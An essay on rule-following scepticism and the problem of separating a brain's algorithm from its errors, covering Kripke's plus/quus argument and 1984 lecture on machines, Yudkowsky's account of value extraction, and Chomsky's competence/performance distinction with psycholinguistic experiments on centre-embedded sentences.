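# Which algorithm does an error-prone brain follow? Rule-following scepticism, competence and performance, and the extraction of values

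## What it means to say that an error-prone brain follows an algorithm

Psychologists and philosophers often describe the brain as a system that computes, taking in information and working through a series of steps to produce an answer or an action. Some proposals would also infer a person's values from that description. If the brain chooses between actions by some procedure, a complete account of that procedure ought to include what the person cares about. But brains make mistakes, and a record of everything a brain does includes them. Anyone who wants to state the procedure has to say which behaviour belongs to it and which is a lapse. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in the brain settles that question, and much of their disagreement goes back to an argument about addition that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982.

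### One wrong sum

A person adding 68 and 57 leaves out the carried 1 and says 115. In the usual column method, 8 and 7 make 15, so one writes down 5 and carries 1; then 6, 5 and the carried 1 make 12, and the answer is 125.

That report of a mistake already assumes an interpretation of what the person was doing. They may know how to add and have slipped, in which case they will answer 125 if asked again tomorrow. They may add by a faulty procedure, having learned the column method without the carry and got such sums wrong ever since. Or they may not be adding at all, but following a different definite rule, which is to add each column separately and, in every column but the leftmost, keep only the last digit. That rule gives 115 for 68 and 57, so in this case the person applied it correctly.

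In mathematics, a function pairs each input with exactly one output. Addition is a function that pairs any two numbers with their sum. The no-carry rule defines a different function. Both give 55 for 21 and 34, where nothing carries, but for 29 and 34 addition gives 63 and the no-carry rule gives 53. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that computes a function, and different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, a person can find a sum by the column method or by pushing two heaps of pebbles together and counting them all.

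A slip is an irregular error that the same person would usually not repeat. A systematic error recurs in a predictable class of cases, such as all sums that require carrying. A malfunction occurs when a physical system departs from the algorithm that someone takes it to implement. It helps to distinguish malfunction from error in general, because the faulty adder's brain may run the no-carry steps flawlessly and still give wrong answers to addition problems.

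| Description of the person | Function that sets the standard | Likely answer to 29 + 34 | Is 115 an error? | Did the brain depart from its algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds, and slipped | Addition | 63 | Yes, a slip | Yes |
| Adds by a faulty procedure | Addition | 53 | Yes, a systematic error | No |
| Follows the no-carry rule | No-carry function | 53 | No | No |

Giving the person more sums will soon show whether they merely slipped. That depends on their dispositions, meaning what they would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise. Someone who slipped is disposed to answer 63 to the next problem, even if nobody sets it.

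Setting more sums cannot distinguish the faulty adder from the follower of the no-carry rule, because both write the same digits in the same order. They differ only in the standard that their answers have to meet. In daily life, it is enough to say that the person was adding because they heard a request for a sum and meant to give one. But something about the person has to make it true that they meant addition. Kripke uses an invented function, "quus", which matches addition only for small numbers, to ask what that could be.

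### Errors and implementation

An algorithm is abstract, and a physical system such as a brain implements it when the system's states and the transitions between them map onto the algorithm's. This depends on how the system's parts interact, not on what they are made of. *Causal Topology* (2019), an essay on a personal blog, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's term for this pattern of interaction, the system's "causal topology". What it takes for a physical system to compute anything is still contentious, and Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) is devoted to the question.

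Even if one accepts this definition, mistakes pose a problem for it. Suppose that implementation requires every transition to match. Then a brain that drops a carry once in a thousand sums implements, instead of the column method, a more complicated algorithm that drops the carry in exactly those cases. Relative to that algorithm, the brain has never made an error. On this strict reading no system ever malfunctions, because some description always fits whatever the system did.

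Suppose instead that a brain follows an algorithm if it matches the algorithm well enough. This is how people ordinarily talk, and it lets the brain count as an adder that sometimes makes mistakes. But we then have to decide which mismatches to allow. The brain may match a similar algorithm with a few different lapses just as well as it matches the column method with a few lapses. Choosing the algorithm with the fewest lapses would favour the strict reading again, since the algorithm with every lapse built in has none. We therefore need a further principle for choosing between algorithms, and most replies to Kripke are attempts to supply one.

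### The smoker

Choices are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a person buys a packet of cigarettes most days and says, apparently sincerely, that they want to quit. One description is that they value smoking more than stopping, and their talk of quitting expresses a weaker wish or a wish to seem sensible. Another is that they value stopping, but something keeps preventing them from acting on that value.

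When someone who hasn't smoked for two months buys a packet of cigarettes at a party, it looks like a slip. If a smoker buys a packet every morning, this could be a systematic error, in which they give too little weight to their future health each time, or it could be no error, because they prefer a cigarette now to better health later. As with the no-carry rule, both explanations can fit every purchase the smoker makes.

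The smoker's case is harder than the adder's in one way. The sum of 68 and 57 is 125 whatever anybody does, so the addition problem has a right answer whether or not the adder was trying to add. We have no separate standard for what the smoker ought to want against which to check the purchases. If such a standard exists, it is in the smoker, mixed up with the behaviour we hoped to check.

### Deriving values from a brain

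Value extraction is the project of deriving what a person values from a description of their brain or behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave an early statement of the idea. He wanted to build a machine that does what is right, so he needed to say what "right" refers to. *The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from a simple planner that uses two labels. "Could" spreads forward from the actions open to the planner, and "should" spreads backward from the outcomes that matter. If saving a child on the railway tracks is right, then so is flipping the switch that stops the train, and so is pulling the string that flips the switch. The planner has a plan when the two labels meet. Yudkowsky proposed that the human sense that one should do something is how the human decision algorithm feels from inside.

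In Yudkowsky's account, "should" stands for whatever leads to the child living when the word is applied to a machine built only to save children, but for a human being it stands for an enormous computation that covers survival, happiness, justice, people's control over their own lives and much else. He also included the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them, so a person's present values only approximate those the full computation would yield. He added that people use this computation every day without knowing its contents, and that nobody can write it down.

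He did not equate what is right with whatever people happen to do. He wrote that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill, killing would still be wrong, and something other than morality would be controlling his actions. On this view, the pill's effects are not part of the algorithm. That is easy to accept because the pill comes from outside and we can compare the person before and after taking it. It is harder to exclude a nicotine craving, which also comes partly from a chemical but may have become part of how the smoker decides over many years, or a bad habit of reasoning, which may have been there from the start.

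Readers noticed this gap, including one commenter who took the proposal to be that someone with a brain scan and a full enough understanding of the brain could extract the computation behind the feeling of "should". The commenter remarked that this left an important black box for somebody to open. Another asked how anyone could know whether a given value comes from the big computation or is just one of our regular biases.

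Misinterpreting the smoker's purchases can do harm in either direction. If the smoker wants to stop but fails to act on that wish, an observer who takes the purchases as evidence of values treats this failure as a value, and anyone who serves the extracted values will keep supplying cigarettes. If the smoker loves smoking and talks of quitting to keep the peace at home, an observer who dismisses the purchases as weakness will leave out something the smoker values, and anyone who relies on the result will take it away. Measuring the smoker's habits more accurately does not prevent either mistake, because both interpretations start from the same habits.

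### The calculator and the cosmic ray

In August 2008, about two weeks after that post, Yudkowsky tried to explain his view again. He suspected that readers who heard him call morality a computation were thinking of something like Microsoft Word, so he called it an "abstracted idealized dynamic" instead. He explained much of this using multiplication. A person who sees a rectangle of pebbles, 19 along one side and 103 along the other, can later work out that it holds 1957 pebbles without looking again, because the answer was implicit in what they already knew. Two calculators with the same circuits will both show 1957, and one can predict that they will agree before seeing either screen. He argued that people likewise reach new moral conclusions by reflection alone, and that different people who reflect separately often reach the same ones.

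Suppose two calculators perform the same calculation, but a cosmic ray strikes a transistor in one of them and it shows 1959. Yudkowsky asked why we should call this calculator wrong rather than just say that the two results differ. A majority vote of calculators is good evidence about the answer, but it cannot make the answer correct. If each of a hundred calculators has a 10% chance of error, no single machine can serve as the standard. We have to idealize and compare every machine with an abstract question that none of them perfectly embodies.

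The struck calculator obeyed every physical law, so physics alone does not make its answer an error. On Yudkowsky's account, an observer modelled the calculator as multiplying 19 by 103, and the calculator "physically departed from the model". He accepted that the struck calculator therefore implements a different computation, and that its output, 1959, answers a different question from the one the observer had in mind.

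This is a sensible account of calculators, because the people who build and use them supply the model, but it helps much less with brains. If an error is a departure from an observer's model, the observer must have the model before finding any errors, and the model is what value extraction was supposed to produce. And if a calculator that departs from the model is implementing a different computation, it is hard to see why the same would not be true of a brain. The person who said 115 would then be answering a different question correctly, and the smoker would be acting on different values.

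Yudkowsky imagined two people, Bob and Sally, who disagree about which wire on a bomb an abstract procedure tells them to cut. One of them may have misapplied the procedure or have a false belief about the bomb, or they may be using one name for two different procedures. A commenter who signed himself Richard asked which facts, about their dispositions or anything else, would determine whether they are talking about different things or about the same thing while one of them miscalculates.

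Another commenter, Psy-Kosh, replied that the computation in question is the underlying one your brain performs when you try to work out what you should do. Richard answered that this only raises the same question again, because the physical facts about a brain don't determine which idealized dynamic it is performing, and "it all depends how you abstract and idealize it". The same neurons fit both an abstraction that includes the dropped carry as part of the algorithm and one that leaves it out.

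In two further replies, commenters played down the problem. One suggested that a person who is merely miscalculating will come round when somebody points out the mistake, but Richard objected that the result may depend on the order in which the corrections arrive. Another accepted the underdetermination and called it an obvious problem for implementation, but doubted that it was a problem for the theory itself. Its seriousness in practice, this commenter said, depends on how well an implementation copes with a wrong model, and bridges stand up even though nobody has a perfect model of the universe. The comparison with bridges gives little support to the doubt about the theory. An engineer with an imperfect model of a bridge lacks facts that more measurement would supply, whereas Richard claims that someone could know every physical fact about the brain and still have to choose between idealizations.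 The practical point is stronger, since drawing the line in slightly the wrong place might do little damage, but the smoker's two descriptions lead to opposite conclusions about what to do.

Yudkowsky's own answer has to come mostly from his earlier writing. In *The Meaning of Right* he assumed that the brain's computation is more or less stable, even if the person cannot state it, and he extended it to arguments the person hasn't heard only "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". When a reader in that discussion worried that the extrapolation might lead to several different results, a reply that appears to be his recommended building an AI that acts only where coherence exists. That is a cautious policy for when one dynamic leads to many results. But Richard was asking how to choose the dynamic, which has to be done before anyone can check whether the extrapolation is coherent.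 Later proposals address that choice explicitly. June Ku's proposal, for example, is to use the interpretation that makes the brain's decisions most rational.

Richard left open one possible reply, that there might be irreducible facts about which idealizations are right. Yudkowsky could hardly use it, because he had insisted that rightness is not an extra physical property of events, and an irreducible fact about the correct idealization of a brain would be much the same kind of extra property, belonging to the brain.

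## Kripke's argument from addition to machines and brains

Richard's objection, that the physical facts about a brain leave open how to idealize it, resembles an argument that philosophers had been debating since the early 1980s. Kripke set out the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a short book on Wittgenstein's later work. Frances points out in *Saul Kripke* that Kripke's 1982 book presented the argument without endorsing it. In lectures in 1984, Kripke applied the same reasoning to calculators and brains, presenting it as his own view.

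### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (You surely have, but there is some number you have never reached, and the example works just as well with that one.) Somebody asks you for 68 plus 57, and you work it out and say 125. A sceptic then tells you that you should have said 5. The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but claims that when you said "plus" in the past, you meant a different function, which Kripke called quus:

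> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer you have given to an addition problem fits quus as well as addition. If you meant quus all along, then 5 is the answer that agrees with your past use of "plus", and you misunderstood that use when you said 125.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which 125 is correct. It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anybody thinks. It is also correct as a reply to the question, provided "plus" means addition. The sceptic disputes only that 125 is correct in the second sense.

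Nobody believes the sceptic's claim, and even Kripke's sceptic concedes that it is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is. The fact has to explain both why you meant addition and why you ought to answer 125 now.

The sceptic is asking which fact, if any, constitutes your having meant addition, not how you know what you meant. He therefore grants you perfect memory, full attention and flawless arithmetic, and lets you cite any kind of fact, including your behaviour, your private thoughts and the state of every neuron. An observer with perfect knowledge of your brain would know every physical candidate, but would still need to say which of them constitutes your meaning addition. This doesn't prove that no fact about the brain could do so, which is why Kripke had to go through the candidates one at a time. If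 none of them determines what you meant in the past, none determines what you mean today either, since today's facts are of the same kinds.

One candidate is an instruction that you gave yourself. Perhaps you learned to add by counting out one heap of marbles, counting out another, pushing them together and counting the lot. The sceptic replies that by "count" you may have meant "quount", which gives the same result as counting for small heaps but a different result for large ones. You could explain "count" with a further instruction, but the sceptic can reinterpret that one too. Eventually you have to stop at an instruction that supposedly has only one reading, and then you have to explain why it can't be reinterpreted like the others.

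Some readers of Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), a blog post on the argument, thought that the regress would stop at Peano's axioms, the standard axioms for arithmetic, which settle the sum of any two numbers, however large. Another reader suggested substituting "Schmeano's axioms". The objection is fair, because axioms are sentences, and the sceptic can ask what fact gives their words one meaning rather than another, just as with "plus".

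### Three objections to dispositions

A more promising candidate is your disposition to answer. On this view, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked, and to mean quus is to be disposed to give the quus value. You were disposed to answer 125 to 68 plus 57 before anyone asked, so you meant addition. This account doesn't rely on an inner instruction that the sceptic could reinterpret, and it covers sums you have never done. Kripke made three objections to it.

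Kripke argued that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, and you have no disposition to give their sum. A function could equal addition for all numbers small enough for you to have any disposition to add them, and equal 5 for the rest. Every answer you would ever give fits both this function and addition.

Kripke rejected the attempt to repair the dispositional account by asking what you would say if you had a bigger brain and a longer life, because we have no idea what you would say. A person given extra brain matter might go mad, or might start answering by a rule like quus. We could stipulate that this enlarged person also carries out your intentions about "plus". They would then give the sum if addition is what you intend, but your intention is what the dispositions were supposed to explain.

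Kripke's objection from error is that people are disposed to make mistakes as well as to get things right. Suppose someone reliably answers 10 to 6 plus 5, 11 to 6 plus 6, and 12 to 6 plus 7. We would ordinarily say that this person means addition and keeps getting it wrong. But if their dispositions determine which function they mean, we have to say that they mean some other function and compute it perfectly. Likewise, on the dispositional view, someone who always leaves out the carry and says 115 for 68 plus 57 means the no-carry function and has never made a mistake.

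We can't work out which function a person means by asking what they would answer if they made no mistakes, because we have to assume a function to identify the mistakes, and we then conclude that they mean whichever function we assumed. If we assume that the person who says 115 means addition, then 115 is a mistake, without it they would have said 125, and we conclude that they mean addition. If we assume that they mean the no-carry function, then 115 is correct, and we conclude that they mean the no-carry function.

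To escape the circle, one would have to identify mistakes without mentioning the function, perhaps by discounting answers people give when tired or distracted. That might remove many slips, but it does little to rule out errors from a faulty procedure that someone has learned thoroughly and applies with full attention.

Kripke's remaining objection would apply even to a person with unlimited dispositions and no tendency to err. The person's dispositions determine what they will say, but having meant addition is supposed to determine what they *should* say, even when they say something else. Kripke thought that almost all the objections to the dispositional view reduce to this one. Philosophers still argue about whether meaning involves an "ought" of this kind, but the objection from error doesn't depend on that dispute. It requires only that some answers are right and others wrong, whether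 or not anybody has a duty to give the right ones.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about a person makes it true that they mean addition. In his "sceptical solution", Kripke gives up looking for such a fact and instead considers when a community is entitled to say that someone means addition. He also remarks that linguists who explain speech by a speaker's competence may have to reconsider what they mean by "competence".

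### The lecture on machines

In the book, Kripke briefly answers the suggestion that a calculator escapes the sceptical argument because it has no words or intentions to misinterpret and addition is simply built into its parts. His answer is mostly in a footnote of about a page and a half that begins from Wittgenstein's remarks on ideal and real machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes a similar remark by Wittgenstein from 1939. Real rods expand and real computers overheat, but Wittgenstein said there is no question of a connecting rod in a diagram expanding or contracting, because it is only a symbol for a rod.

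Kripke returned to the subject in two public lectures in 1984, one at Duke University and one at a Wittgenstein conference in Austria. Other philosophers know the Austrian lecture mostly through two accounts. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, worked from a transcript and tried to keep his own views separate from Kripke's. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, used the transcript and some tape recordings. Buechner later wrote that, except in direct quotations, he did not separate what Kripke said from his own remarks on it, so Burgess is the safer guide to Kripke's views.

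The lecture still appears to be unpublished. In 2016, according to Burgess, the Saul Kripke Center in New York was editing the transcript for eventual publication. The Center's *Published Articles*, which runs to 2024, does not include the lecture, and the Center's *Books* shows no new volume since 2013. The Center's *SKC Newsletter 2* (2026) mentions the lecture, under the title "Lessons on Functionalism and Automata", alongside transcripts of other lectures and Kripke's letters.

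Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. He concentrated on a version that Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s and later gave up, which held that the mind is to the brain as a program is to a computer. A mechanical adder carries a 1 by turning a gear and an electronic adder does it by sending a pulse, but both perform the same step of the program. On Putnam's view, someone who multiplies 13 by 14 in their head does so because their brain is running a certain subroutine. Kripke asked what makes it a subroutine for multiplying.

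Suppose we say that a brain gives the correct product for every pair of numbers. Brains have limited storage, and Kripke thought the realistic comparison was with a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of internal states. He spent much of the lecture on what such machines can do. A finite automaton can add numbers of any length if it receives them one pair of digits at a time from the right, because it only has to store whether there is a 1 to carry. But no finite automaton can multiply numbers of unlimited length.

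The standard proof uses a machine that reads one digit of each number at every step and writes one digit of the answer. The machine has to multiply a 1 followed by n zeros by itself, where n is larger than the machine's number of states. The answer is a 1 followed by 2n zeros. After n + 1 steps the machine has read both numbers and written n + 1 zeros, and it still has to write n − 1 zeros before the final 1. It has nothing left to read, so each further step depends only on its current state. Since n is larger than the number of states, the machine must return to an earlier state before it writes the 1. From then on it repeats the same steps and writes zeros for ever.

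If multiplying means getting every product right, then nobody who relies on a finite brain can multiply. A functionalist could reply that the brain implements a program for a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory. Kripke said that "Turing machine" is a misleading name for an abstract program that hardware may carry out. But every physical device sometimes makes errors and eventually breaks down permanently, so none gives the right product for every pair of numbers either.

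Other functions therefore fit whatever the device does. Burgess calls one of them "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product for numbers below N and zero for everything else, where N is a power of 10 larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. We can test for quus by asking for 68 plus 57, but nobody will ever set a problem on which multiplication and nultiplication differ, so nultiplication fits every output that any brain or calculator will ever produce as well as multiplication does.

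The question arises for ordinary calculators well before N. One of Feser's readers described a pocket calculator that shows "Error" when a result exceeds 10<sup>99</sup>. It may be an adding machine that fails for large numbers, or a machine that perfectly performs an operation whose result is "Error" above that limit. Another reader, a computer scientist, said that the basic instructions of any 32-bit or 64-bit processor can only handle numbers up to a limit, and concluded that all computers "quadd".

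### Malfunction as a relation

Most people would say that the calculator multiplies because it would give the product if it never malfunctioned or broke down. Kripke's response to this is, in Burgess's view, the most crucial point of the whole discussion. We talk as if malfunctioning were a physical property of a machine, like being hot or weighing a kilogram. But a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is *supposed* to do, and physicists gave up explaining things by what they are supposed to do four centuries ago. What we can say in physical terms is that a machine malfunctions *considered as an implementation of a given program*. Malfunction is a relation between an object and a program. (Strictly it has a third term, because one can map the object's states onto the program's in different ways, but Burgess leaves this out for simplicity.)

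Suppose a machine shows 5 when someone enters 68 + 57. It has malfunctioned if we treat it as running a program for addition, but if we treat it as running a program for quus, it is working properly and 125 would have been the malfunction. Feser makes the same point about worn parts. If a gear sticks, some eccentric program requires it to stick at that moment, and relative to that program it would be a malfunction for the gear to turn freely.

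Once we have chosen a program, it may be a plain physical fact whether the machine departs from it. But we cannot use malfunctions to choose the program, because what counts as a malfunction depends on which program we choose. Someone who says that a brain follows whichever algorithm it carries out when it isn't malfunctioning has therefore made an incomplete claim until they name the algorithm that defines a malfunction. Yudkowsky described a malfunction in this relative way when he wrote that the calculator struck by a cosmic ray had departed from the observer's model.

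Several of Feser's readers thought that opening the machine would settle whether it added or quadded. One of them, a former programmer, was sure that we could tell from the logic gates even if we found the calculator on an alien planet. An engineer who examined the gates could predict what the calculator would show for inputs nobody had tried. But the engineer could predict the effects of a corroded contact just as well as those of a sound one, and the question was which of the two is a defect. Engineers make such judgments with confidence, but it is disputed whether they base them on the mechanism alone or also on assumptions about what people build machines for.

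### Calculators have designers

In ordinary life we don't notice that malfunction is relative to a program, because nearly every machine we meet has a maker. The people who designed a calculator meant it to add, and we can ask them or read the manual. Their intention determines the program, so a wrong sum is a malfunction. Kripke contrasted this with an object that had fallen from the sky. It might behave exactly like a calculator, but nobody's intention would determine that its program was addition rather than quus.

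The brain is like the object from the sky. No human designed it, since a designer would already need a brain, and Kripke noted that functionalists would not usually want to say that a god did. Burgess adds that even a divine designer would not help us without telling us what the design was for. Feser worries that if a god had programmed us, the meaning of our thoughts would lie outside us, as the meaning of a written sentence lies in its readers and not in the ink. He also reports Buechner's objection to the idea that natural selection could do a designer's work without intentions: for any program it could have given us, some other program would have had equal survival value.

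Designers' intentions determine which function a calculator computes only if those intentions are definite. If the sceptic is right, nothing about the designer makes it true that they intended addition rather than quus, and then the calculator doesn't add either. So we can say that a calculator adds as long as we assume that people can mean addition. We can no longer assume this when someone proposes to infer an algorithm from a human brain.

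### Buechner, Stabler and Burgess

Buechner presents the argument as a circle. We can tell which function a machine computes only if we idealize its behaviour by leaving out the breakdowns, but we can do that only if we already know which function it computes. If we don't idealize, the machine might be computing any function, because what we take for a breakdown might be part of its normal operation. Buechner puts this in terms of what we can know, but the same circle arises for Kripke's question about what makes it true that the machine computes a particular function. Buechner also considers an appeal to what the machine would have done had it not broken down, and answers that this presupposes a particular program.

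Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extended the argument from minds to computers. Computer scientists usually define a computer as a physical machine that performs physical computations. If no physical fact determines which function a machine computes, that threatens this definition, and Buechner thought we might never know what computers are. Each step of a machine's operation may be normal for one function or a breakdown in computing another, so the number of candidate functions grows as the machine runs. He considered this strong scepticism, in which no source of evidence for a claim remains, and not just what he called weak scepticism, in which we lack one kind of evidence but could still find another. Someone might reply that the user decides what a computer computes, but Buechner asked which user decides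 and what that user would have to understand.

Stabler (1987) gave an early reply in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*. He read Kripke as objecting that no one can say without circularity that a physical system realizes a particular function with infinitely many inputs. He argued that one small and natural addition to the usual definition of physical computation answers this objection and is enough to save functionalism as well.

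An account of normal operation has to distinguish it from breakdown without mentioning the function the system computes. For a calculator, we could list a range of voltages and temperatures and require every part to be intact. A defender of Kripke would ask why the parts must be intact, since a worn gear is just as physical as a new one and is the right part for some other program. If there is a good reason to prefer the new gear that doesn't depend on what the gear is for, Stabler's reply to Kripke succeeds. The most obvious reason for a manufactured part is that somebody designed it that way, but we can't give that reason for a neuron.

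Burgess accepts the argument against Putnam's version of functionalism but doubts that it reaches as far as Kripke thought. Many functionalists compare the mind to no program at all. They define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what typically brings it about and what it typically leads to. On the version that David Lewis developed, pain is roughly the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to make people want to be rid of it. Kripke believed that his refutation would carry over to such views with small changes. Burgess couldn't see how, and asked what the gap between abstract ideals and concrete implementations has to do with causal roles. (He rejects Lewis's account of pain for another reason, which is that it leaves out how pain feels. He also asks how Kripke would answer Lewis's followers, who hold that some functions are more natural than others, whatever human beings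 find simple.)

The doubt seems reasonable, because a theory of what typically causes what doesn't cover infinitely many inputs and already allows for exceptions. But such a theory may still have trouble with typical errors. Suppose we define a preference as a state that typically leads a person to pursue its object. A smoker who buys a packet every morning is in a state that typically leads to cigarettes, so by this definition they prefer to smoke. To say that the craving interferes with what the smoker really prefers, we must take "typically" to mean something other than "usually", such as "when everything is working as it should". Kripke's question about malfunction then applies to the smoker too.

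## Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance

Well before Kripke published his argument, linguists were describing how people would speak if nothing interfered. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of their language "competence" and their use of it in actual situations "performance". This distinction suggests a way to separate the algorithm a person follows from their errors in following it. One describes what the person knows, separately describes what interferes, and counts whatever the interference produces as an error.

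### The ideal speaker

For Chomsky, linguistic theory is mainly about an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by limited memory, distraction or mistakes. Real speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan halfway through a sentence. Linguists and children learning the language both have to work out from such speech which system of rules the speakers have mastered.

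A generative grammar states those rules explicitly. It assigns a structure to each of infinitely many sentences, showing how the ideal speaker understands them. Chomsky stressed that a grammar is not a model of a speaker, because it leaves out the steps by which anybody produces or interprets a sentence. It is more like a function than an algorithm, since many procedures could pair the same sentences with the same structures. A complete account of competence would let us identify a speaker's errors, but not the algorithm the speaker's brain runs.

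The mistakes that Chomsky set aside could be "random or characteristic". The characteristic ones are the systematic errors on which Kripke based his objection from error. Chomsky wrote that dispositions could be evidence of the underlying rules but could not be what linguistics is about, and he did not rely on them to identify such errors. He did not rely on speakers' accounts of their own competence either, since most of the rules are far from consciousness and those accounts can be wrong.

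### Sentences that overload memory

"The nurse is my cousin" is easy to understand, and so is "The nurse who the doctor hired is my cousin." We can describe the doctor in the same way as the nurse, which gives "The nurse who the doctor who the patients trusted hired is my cousin." Most people lose track of this sentence, although it only says that the patients trusted the doctor, the doctor hired the nurse, and the nurse is my cousin. Linguists call it doubly centre-embedded, because one clause sits in the middle of another, which sits in the middle of the sentence.

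Chomsky used a sentence of this form to distinguish grammatical sentences from acceptable ones. A sentence is acceptable if it sounds natural and people understand it at once, without analysing it on paper. Acceptability belongs to performance and grammaticality to competence. The sentence about the nurse is hardly acceptable, but it is grammatical, because the rules for interpreting one embedded clause apply in the same way to two.

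A sceptic could propose a capped grammar, which is the usual grammar of English plus a ban on putting one such clause inside another. Like quus, the capped grammar fits nearly everything people say, because doubly embedded sentences are very rare in ordinary speech. If speakers have the usual grammar, they know how to interpret the sentence about the nurse but run out of memory, whereas if they have the capped grammar, they are right to reject it and there is no failure for memory limits to explain.

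Chomsky argued that the difficulty comes from the overall shape of the sentence, not from any particular rule. Limiting how many times a rule can apply wouldn't help, because several different rules that each apply once can make a sentence unmanageable. People can follow "John's brother's father's uncle" or "the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", and a reader with a fixed amount of memory could follow such phrases at any length. But in the sentence about the nurse, the reader has to remember that the nurse needs a verb while starting on the doctor, and that the doctor needs one too while starting on the patients. Each further level needs more memory, so deep enough nesting exceeds any fixed amount, much as long multiplications were beyond the finite automaton in Kripke's lecture.

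The method is to posit a grammar and limits on memory and attention, and to explain what people do by the two together. Its main attraction is that a single limit on memory explains why many different constructions are hard, while someone who blamed the grammar would need a separate ban for each. But it also lets a theorist accommodate an awkward observation by adding a limit instead of changing the grammar. For example, Chomsky thought that nesting a clause inside another of the same kind was probably harder than nesting different kinds, which a shortage of memory alone doesn't explain. He suggested that the brain may also have difficulty starting a procedure for analysing a phrase while it is still running the same procedure. This additional limit may well be real.

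### The missing verb

People also accept sentences that the grammar forbids. On a quick reading, "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated" can seem perfectly good. "Had sent over" goes with "the service" and "was well decorated" goes with "the apartment", but "the maid" has no verb. In the complete version, "was cleaning every week" follows "sent over".

Edward Gibson and James Thomas tested this illusion with a questionnaire in 1999. English speakers rated sentences without the middle verb no worse than complete ones. In experiments by Morten Christiansen and Maryellen MacDonald, people saw the sentences one word at a time and judged after each word whether the sentence was still grammatical. They rated the incomplete sentences better than the complete ones, even when the experimenters controlled for length.

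Gibson and Thomas explained the illusion by counting what a reader has to keep in mind. By the time the reader reaches "the service", they expect three verbs. For each of the two embedded clauses they also expect a gap, the place where the noun that the clause describes would normally go. An expectation generally uses one unit of memory for every new person or thing that the reader has met since forming it. The middle verb and its gap use two units each, because the maid and the service have both appeared since then. The innermost verb and its gap use one each, and Gibson and Thomas assume that the main verb uses none. The middle clause therefore uses four of the six units. An overloaded reader drops the expectation that uses the most memory, and then doesn't notice that the middle verb is missing.

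Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010), in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, looked for the same effect while people were reading. In their first experiment, 49 English speakers pressed a key to reveal each word of sentences such as "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice." Half the time the middle verb, "hurt", was missing. Readers took an estimated third longer over the word after the final verb when the sentence was complete than when "hurt" was missing. Two more experiments, one tracking 47 readers' eye movements, also found that the complete sentences were harder.

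The comprehension questions show how badly people cope with these sentences. In the first experiment, readers answered 58% of yes-or-no questions correctly after complete sentences and 66% after incomplete ones, when guessing would give about 50%. (The researchers drew no theoretical conclusions from these scores, because they had set the questions only to make people read for meaning.)

German readers showed the opposite pattern. When the middle verb was missing, 39 German speakers reading word by word took about 15% longer to read the word after the final verb. In an eye-tracking experiment, 51 others spent longer rereading the final verb when the middle verb was missing, but the difference on the next word was not statistically significant.

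German requires commas around these clauses, so Vasishth and colleagues added commas to the English sentences and tested two more groups. English speakers still found the incomplete sentences easier. The researchers favoured the explanation that German readers get a lot of practice in waiting for a verb, because German subordinate clauses always end with one. They allowed that German readers may also have learned to use commas as a cue and English readers have not.

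English speakers' dispositions therefore fit the rule that three nouns nested in this way need only two verbs, a rule linguists call wrong. If dispositions determined the rule, the sentence about the apartment would be correct English for these speakers. Linguists have good reason to call its apparent correctness an illusion, since the same speakers give every noun its verb in simpler sentences, and anyone who stops to ask what the maid did can see that her verb is missing.

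But the German results make it harder to blame a memory limit that is separate from knowledge of the language. If learning German helps people to remember a verb they are waiting for, then we can't measure memory on its own and subtract its effects to reveal the grammar. Vasishth and colleagues also mention a model that accounts for both the English and the German results. It is based on a simple recurrent network, a small program that learns to predict each word from the words before it. The same connections in such a network are responsible for what it has learned and for what it forgets, so its grammar isn't stored separately from its memory limit. Human brains may be organised differently, but these experiments don't show that they are.

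### Kripke's charge and Chomsky's reply

In a footnote to his 1982 book, Kripke said that he found the familiar arguments for Chomsky's distinction persuasive, but he thought that competence was a normative notion, not a dispositional one. To attribute competence to someone is to say that some of their responses accord with their rules and others do not. We can understand that only if we already understand what it is to follow a rule. So saying that the person who answered 115 has a competence for addition restates the claim that the sceptic challenged.

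Chomsky replied in *Knowledge of Language* (1986). He agreed that competence is not a disposition, but denied that it is normative. A linguist who attributes a rule to a speaker is describing a state of that person's mind, and ultimately of their brain, without saying how they ought to talk. The linguist can use as evidence the speaker's judgments, other languages, and how children learn. Chomsky thought that all children start with much the same capacity for language, and that a theory of this capacity should explain why they end up with one grammar and not a strange rival that fits the same sentences. Such a theory could turn out to be wrong, and some rival will always fit the evidence so far. He regarded this as the ordinary uncertainty of science, and no reason to doubt that there are facts about which rules people follow.

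That is a good answer to how linguists could know which grammar a speaker has. But Kripke's sceptic asks what fact makes it true that the speaker has that grammar. If there is no such fact, linguists have no grammar to discover.

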